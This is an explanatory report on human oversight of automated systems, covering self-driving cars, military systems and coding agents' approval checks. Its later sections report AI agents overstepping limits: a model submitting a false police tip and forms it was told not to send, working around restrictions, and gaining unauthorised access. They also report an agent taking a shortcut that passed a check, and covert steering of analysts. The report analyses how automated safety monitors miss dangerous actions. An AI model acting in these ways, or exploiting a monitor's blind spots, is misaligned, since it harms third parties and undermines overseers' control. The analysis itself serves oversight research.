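Hovda and colleagues think that in Europe, current guidelines and the AI Act's requirement for human oversight allow AI to replace at most one of the two radiologists. They add that the Act's idea of oversight still needs to be defined, and that the definition might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk scans. Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want further studies of the legal and safety questions, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

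Radiologists could audit a random sample of the unread scans, but at the rate in Córdoba, an audit of 3,000 scans would find only one or two cancers on average.

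## Can a person step in when there are only seconds to act?

A person can rescue a fast-moving system only if there is time to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. A car at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 90 metres during a three-second takeover, before it begins to slow down. Driverless taxis handle emergencies themselves and send remote workers questions that can usually wait. This has gone wrong when many cars requested help at once, when a worker gave the wrong answer, and when a car failed to detect that it had a problem.

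### The time budget

If a car needs a person to take over and brake, the distance it covers before stopping is

v × t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t is the takeover time and a is the deceleration. The table assumes a speed of 30 metres per second and firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 m | 94 m |
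| 3 seconds | 90 m | 154 m |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 214 m |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 364 m |

In experiments where the car signals the driver to take over, the average response time is usually a few seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert was a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

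Average takeover times are a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020) make this point about the pooled studies in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, and add that a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Roughly one in ten would then need more than 5 seconds, and at 30 metres per second each of them would travel at least 60 metres further than the average driver before braking.

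### Watching the road without reacting

A supervising driver may get no alert, because the car doesn't detect that it is about to fail. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automated car would hit unless the driver stepped in.

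In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, and neither reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. These drivers had noticed the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it, so a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road would not have identified them as a risk. With so few drivers, the true share could be about 19% to 39%, and a garbage bag is less alarming than a pedestrian. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any system that relies on a supervisor to catch a rare failure. Results from track tests have been more encouraging when the car gives a clear, early request to take over.

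### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

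| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
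| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software gave the operator no alert. If it still could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after the pause, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

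The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any operator to use. Earlier in the same trip, the operator had taken 3 seconds to respond to an alert. The only real protection was for the operator to watch the road continuously and see the danger without an alert. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

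The operator was not paying attention. A television show was streaming on the operator's phone account throughout the trip, and the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and too little protection against complacency, which it considers a typical effect of automation. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and so had many chances to learn that the car could usually handle it.

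The car had a factory-fitted emergency brake that did not depend on the operator, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact and prevented the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

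A rough calculation gives a similar answer for Uber's own system. When the system detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. At the braking force police measured for the car on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop. If it had braked fully at once, it would have missed her or hit her at low speed. Uber later let the system brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could not prevent a collision.

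### Asking a remote worker for advice

Driverless taxis have nobody in the driver's seat, so they need another way to handle situations their software can't interpret. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote workers help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks can request advice about situations such as an unusual road closure. The truck's software still does the driving and follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

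Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has a similar arrangement. According to its letter to Markey, its cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when they could proceed confidently. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

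The remote workers are not there to prevent collisions. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, according to Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing, however, limits how much help its cars can get. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or an average of less than two minutes per ride. That rules out continuous supervision but would still allow several short requests on every ride.

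Markey's office is particularly concerned about network delay, which is about 150 milliseconds each way for Waymo's American workers and 250 for those in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second would matter a great deal for someone steering a car remotely, but it matters much less for advice, because the worker takes far longer than that to understand the scene and the car can reject an outdated suggestion.

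Tesla lets remote workers drive its robotaxis as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is nearly stationary, and can't go faster than 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes collisions with a parked car, a dumpster, a tree stump, a fence and a construction barrier, all at 9 mph or less. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its workers take control, so we can't tell from these five crashes how risky remote driving is. The speed limit seems to have kept the damage small.

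### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

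The car had already acted correctly, and the review made the result worse. Time pressure was probably not the main problem, because the car was stationary and could have waited. Markey's office asks whether the worker had a US licence and whether the network was slow, but the worker was in Michigan, where Waymo's connections are relatively fast.

A wrong "yes" in this case delays an empty car for a minute or so, but a wrong "no" could kill a child. Waymo could require a second worker to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped until its own sensors detect that the stop arms have folded away. Either rule would make some cars wait unnecessarily.

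### When every car asks at once

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed some answers.

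The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The 829 Waymos in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. About 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on, but SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. One blocked an ambulance and delayed it by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

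The standard queue formula is too optimistic here because it assumes that requests for help arrive independently. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, with 70 workers free and each answer taking 30 seconds, the last car would have waited about six minutes. Stopped cars also block others, which may then need help themselves. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that workers may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

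Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault. A company can plan for this by testing how many simultaneous requests its staff can handle and withdrawing cars before the queue gets too long. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its remote workers' workload and reduces the number of available taxis if necessary.

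### When the car doesn't know it needs help

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and that the next day another had tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

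Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. When a car does not recognise that a road is closed, nothing triggers a request for help, so hiring more remote workers would not solve the problem. This is the same weakness as a wrong score given with high confidence, except that here there is no time for a later audit to catch the error.

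One remedy is a trigger that does not depend on the car's uncertainty. For example, a list of planned road closures could make the car avoid a stretch of freeway even if it looks clear. The car would still have to recognise sudden closures and police operations itself.

### Are driverless taxis safer?

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes later company figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in the city tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell.

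The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers is fairly strong, but the main comparisons come from the company and depend on how well the human drivers' roads and conditions match those of the taxis. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that we still don't know whether driverless cars are safer. Deaths are particularly hard to compare. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would have only about three over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Smaller fleets have even less data, and many of Tesla's robotaxis still have safety drivers.

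Crash rates also leave out harms such as a blocked ambulance. They cover the whole service, including its remote workers, so comparing them with human drivers' crash rates can't show whether the remote workers make the cars safer. To show that, companies would have to report how often the workers' advice corrects the car's plan and how often it makes the plan worse.

### When the machine overrides the pilot

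In some fighter jets, the machine corrects the person instead. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

The hard part was deciding when the system should act. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and a system that interrupted them would be dangerous in combat and would soon lose their trust. So the designers used flight tests to find out how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to act later still, in roughly the last second and a half when recovery is possible. By then a competent pilot who was aware of the danger would almost always have acted, so an activation is rarely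 a false alarm. Pilots can also override the system.

Uber's engineers also delayed action to avoid false alarms, but they left the final action to a person. On the F-16, the system acts if the pilot doesn't, so the delay gives the pilot a chance to respond without making survival depend on it. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn and the aircraft dived. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio to pull up, but the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

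By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s. Counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious and harder when the pilot might have recovered. The method suits this problem unusually well because the ground doesn't move and pulling up is nearly always the safe response.

### The Patriot shootdowns

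Having more than a few seconds is not enough if the operator has no good way to check the machine's output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the jet's identification signal was not working.

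The British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the other aircraft in the area. They had also been given little training in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

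Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

This trust was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged only nine enemy missiles. If the system had misclassified just one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile. An operator who knew this would want independent evidence, such as a report from another radar, before firing.

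Waiting is not always safe, since a real missile could have killed the battery's crew. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* warns that newer military systems shorten the steps towards a strike to minutes or seconds, leaving people little real control even when they make the final decision. The rules on such weapons and the blame placed on their operators also raise questions about the purpose of this control.

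### Setting a threshold for fast systems

To time an alert, a designer can take the last moment at which action would still prevent harm and subtract the time a slow but competent person needs to respond. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its driver takes 5 seconds to respond, the alert must come at least 214 metres before the obstacle. The car covers 150 metres before the driver responds and needs the other 64 to brake. If the sensors can't reliably detect danger that early, the car has to act by itself. Lowering the alert threshold would warn the driver earlier but also cause more false alarms.

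The system should first put itself in a state where waiting does little harm. People can then decide whether a stopped car should drive around an obstacle, or whether a fleet should keep running during a power cut. They also need enough information to disagree with the machine, and enough practice to keep up the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode.

A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but not in a freeway lane or in front of an ambulance. Before a company opens a new route, it should therefore check that its cars can reach a safe place there without help and that its staff can respond to all the cars that might stop at once. If they can't, it should run fewer cars or stay off that route.

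## Does approving each action make AI agents safer?

Asking a person to approve every action probably adds little safety when there are dozens of requests and nearly all are harmless. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven, while an automated check blocked about nine in ten. The gap may be smaller for developers protecting their own systems. The experiment also can't show how the check compares with someone who reads every request carefully.

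### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on a developer's computer. If a developer asks it to delete a project's old test files, it can read and search the files without asking. In manual mode, which used to be the default, it shows the developer each file change or command it proposes and waits for an answer before proceeding. The type of action determines when the agent stops for review, and the user is the reviewer.

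A long job can produce hundreds of these requests. Users approved 93% of them according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). As the refund example showed, approval rates alone don't prove carelessness. The settings people choose are stronger evidence. By mid-2026, 62% of users had turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

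A developer can instead run the agent in a sandbox, which prevents its commands from reaching the network or the rest of the computer. This is safe, but the developer has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

### Handing the approvals to another model

Auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team plans in August, replaces the prompt with an automated check. Fixed rules first let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and narrow commands the user has chosen to allow. Edits to files inside the project also go through, because the developer can review them later in version history.

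Everything else goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no and that Anthropic instructs to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

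The check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the check's decision, and the results because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The drawback is that the check lacks context. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job, for example, the check can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

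### What the second look costs

Anthropic's March figures show what happens to both kinds of error when the slower look follows the fast filter.

| | Safe actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous, the filter alone would block about 850 safe actions and miss fewer than one dangerous one on average. With the second look, the check would block about 40 safe actions and miss 1.7 dangerous ones, so it would avoid roughly 800 false alarms for each extra miss. That is a good trade if a miss means redoing an hour's work, since the agent usually only has to try again after a false alarm, but not if a miss could delete a company's customer database.

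The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the check missed about 9. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which is again the problem of selective outcomes.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

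Three blocks in a row is a well-chosen trigger for returning to human approval. If false alarms struck 0.4% of safe actions independently, three in a row would be almost impossible. A run of three therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the check keeps misjudging the same task, and a person can sort out either problem. But a dangerous action might get through before the third block. If the agent tried three equally dangerous methods, and the check had an independent 17% chance of missing each, there would be a 43% chance that at least one got through.

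### One dangerous command among the safe ones

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

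The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. People likewise did worse on the animal photographs that were difficult for a model.

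Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline resembles that of Turan's simulated reviewer, who tires as cases accumulate, and fits the finding that people miss rare targets more often. Some of the decline may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

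### How far the experiment reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the study supports a change that makes the product more convenient. The testers also had little to lose, and someone who approves a strange command in a test environment might reject it on a computer that holds years of their own work.

The study estimates the average catch rate fairly precisely, at 12% to 16%, but because each tester saw only one planted command, it can't show whether a careful minority would catch nearly all of them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the automated check to catch than real cases in which the user has partly agreed to the action.

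The comparison counts only misses, so a check that blocked every action would have scored 100%. The 89% should therefore be reported with a false-alarm rate. The March false-alarm rate of 0.4% suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but it was measured on an earlier version and a different set of actions.

Even so, these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result. If developers working on their own code were five times as good as the testers at catching dangerous commands, they would catch 68%, well short of auto mode's 89%. Auto mode is probably safer than manual approval for people who click through their prompts.

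The evidence is much weaker for careful reviewers. In a March article, Anthropic called auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. In August, it still advised people to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on).

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

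This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In March, Anthropic had advised against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. Developers who followed that advice would have used manual approval for their riskiest work, where the same kind of mistake does more damage. Other differences may make manual approval look safer. For example, auto mode lets the agent work longer without a break, so each session has more chances to go wrong.

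The percentages also depend on which sessions the software flagged. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the software flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, the published rates would mean about six seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Auto mode would then be no safer. To settle this, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions, or assign the mode at random.

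Serious harm still occurred in some sessions with manual approval. In each one, either someone approved the harmful action or an earlier permission allowed it without a prompt. Outside firms also tried to defeat auto mode, which stopped most or all of their attacks.

### A similar check at Cursor

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has its own automated check, Auto-review, which is the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. As in Claude Code, a blocked agent receives an explanation and often finds another way, so only about 7% of chats are interrupted even once. Some of Cursor's corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

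Cursor's check can open files in the project before it decides. This helps when a command runs a script, because the command may look harmless when the script isn't. Anthropic's check can evaluate a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but it doesn't receive the contents of files that the agent only read. However, opening files may also expose Cursor's check to misleading text in them.

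Gomes and McPeak tested Auto-review on 6,122 labelled actions from their own company's work and on invented dangerous actions. They also ran the same case repeatedly and took mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, as a sign that the instructions were unclear. This test is useful because an inconsistent check could let an agent get a blocked action through by retrying it.

Their published figures measure interruptions, not safety. A check that approved everything would interrupt nobody, so the 4% and 7% can't show whether Auto-review is better or worse than auto mode. Cursor would have to publish the share of dangerous actions that Auto-review misses to make that comparison possible.

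### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before work begins. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but 3% of requests to approve a single action. One explanation is that people pay more attention to a plan, because it describes the work in words and users see it before anything has happened.

The difference in rates is weaker evidence of attention than it looks, however, because a plan covers many actions. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each one, a plan with 16 actions would attract at least one objection

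1 − 0.97^16 = 39%

of the time. People might therefore be no more critical of plans than of single commands. But they would raise their objections in one decision instead of 16, and before the agent had done work that they didn't want.

Many users who reject a plan probably just prefer a different approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a danger. A plan might include "remove unused files" without showing that the company still needs one of them, and the agent may change its plan after an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Reviewing the plan can replace many of the routine prompts, but something still has to check the actions.

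### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users seem to move away from approving individual actions but still supervise the agent to some extent. Anthropic's self-published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without any approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
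| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how users supervise the agent, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That may be right, but the figures don't show that the interruptions prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but none of the five main reasons was specifically about danger. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And an interruption comes too late if the agent has already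 done something it can't undo.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An AI model made that judgment from limited context, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, asking for approval only before irreversible actions would produce about 8 requests per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. Each request would deserve attention, and the reviewer would be much less likely to have just approved a long series of others.

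Agents can also ask for help on their own initiative. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such requests are a useful addition to fixed rules but a poor substitute for them, because language models' own thresholds for escalating to a human vary widely and unpredictably.

Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action, because the rule would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the testers' results support it. The results don't support removing approvals entirely, since requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions would avoid most of the problem the testers had.

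### When every step is harmless and the result is wrong

Some failures involve no dangerous action, so neither a person nor an automated check would find anything to block. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describe one from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. The task was to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group.

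Instead, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The scientists noticed the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With a different fly, it could have given a badly wrong result.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires people to know what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in on time. An approval prompt mostly provides the last of these. For example, a person who doesn't know that the agent should have treated each fly separately can't make good use of the chance to pause it.

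They describe three ways to supervise an agent, each with a weakness. The first is to audit its work afterwards, as the scientists did. This can take far longer than the task seems to justify. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

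The second is to monitor the agent as it works. Passi and Singh recommend showing people a few signs of trouble instead of a complete log. In the same laboratory, a researcher checked an analysis of walking flies with a simple graph of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so the researcher could see at a glance whether the agent was still measuring walking. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label could be off by one frame while the lines still looked right.

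The third is to steer the agent before it starts, by limiting the files it can reach or specifying the method. Specifying more leaves less room for a shortcut like the one with the fly, but a scientist who spells out every step has done much of the work the agent was supposed to do.

The case against relying on approvals alone is convincing, because the fly example shows a kind of error that approvals can't catch. The evidence for the alternatives is weaker, since it comes mainly from observing one laboratory and from interviews. Passi and Singh did not measure how many errors each method catches.

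### Giving reasons before approving

Another way to improve approvals is to make people think before they give them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the software would also prompt them to answer a question, such as what assumption their approval rests on. A developer about to approve deleting a database might answer "this is the test copy" and then check whether it is.

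The extra effort limits where this can work. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 100 approvals would take 50 minutes, and people would soon start pasting the same sentence into the box. Requiring answers only for irreversible actions, roughly 8 in every 1,000, would take four minutes per 1,000 actions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and recommend combining these steps with other measures, such as reviewing related changes as one batch.

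The paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them on people approving an agent's actions. A related experiment by Anthropic researchers gives some reason for doubt. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts ended up with the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

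Stating a view first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. Analysts who had already expressed a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Asking for reasons after the agent has argued for an option may be even less useful, because people can repeat what it told them. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, and only 15% credited the AI.

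Both options in this experiment were reasonable, so switching was not a mistake. People may resist more when the agent proposes something dangerous. Anthropic could test this by repeating its planted-command study and requiring half of the testers to write a reason before each high-stakes approval.

### Finding out ten weeks later

When nobody approves an agent's actions in advance, safety depends on how quickly somebody notices a mistake. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting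 forms.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police the following week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those ten weeks following a false lead, and the model could have sent more tips in the meantime.

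The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. In another test, Search Engine Journal reports, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. A rule that the model has to apply itself can fail this way. Software that holds every form submission until a person or an automated check approves it would not depend on the model recognising the last page.

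Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. This matters for auto mode because, when it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and prompts it to find another way. This works well when the agent looks for a safer method, but an agent that treats the block as an obstacle will look for a method the check doesn't detect.

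Searches of past records can also take a long time to find a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator.

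Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would have needed about 85 years to read the 9.2 million, and a random audit of the full set would almost certainly have found none of the four. Automated searches are the only practical way to look for events this rare. A company that ran them every day instead of after an incident could find a false tip within a day or so, using about the same amount of computing per transcript.

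## Why require human review where it does not raise accuracy?

Laws often require human oversight even where evidence suggests it won't reduce errors. Some reasons for requiring it are valid even if the reviewer is no more accurate than the system. For example, people may deserve a chance to contest a decision about them. But few of these reasons require a person to approve every case.

### What the law requires

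Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026). The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override a single output and stop the whole system.

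When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as their face, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. This is the article's only numerical requirement. It doesn't specify which cases a system must escalate or how many errors a reviewer has to catch.

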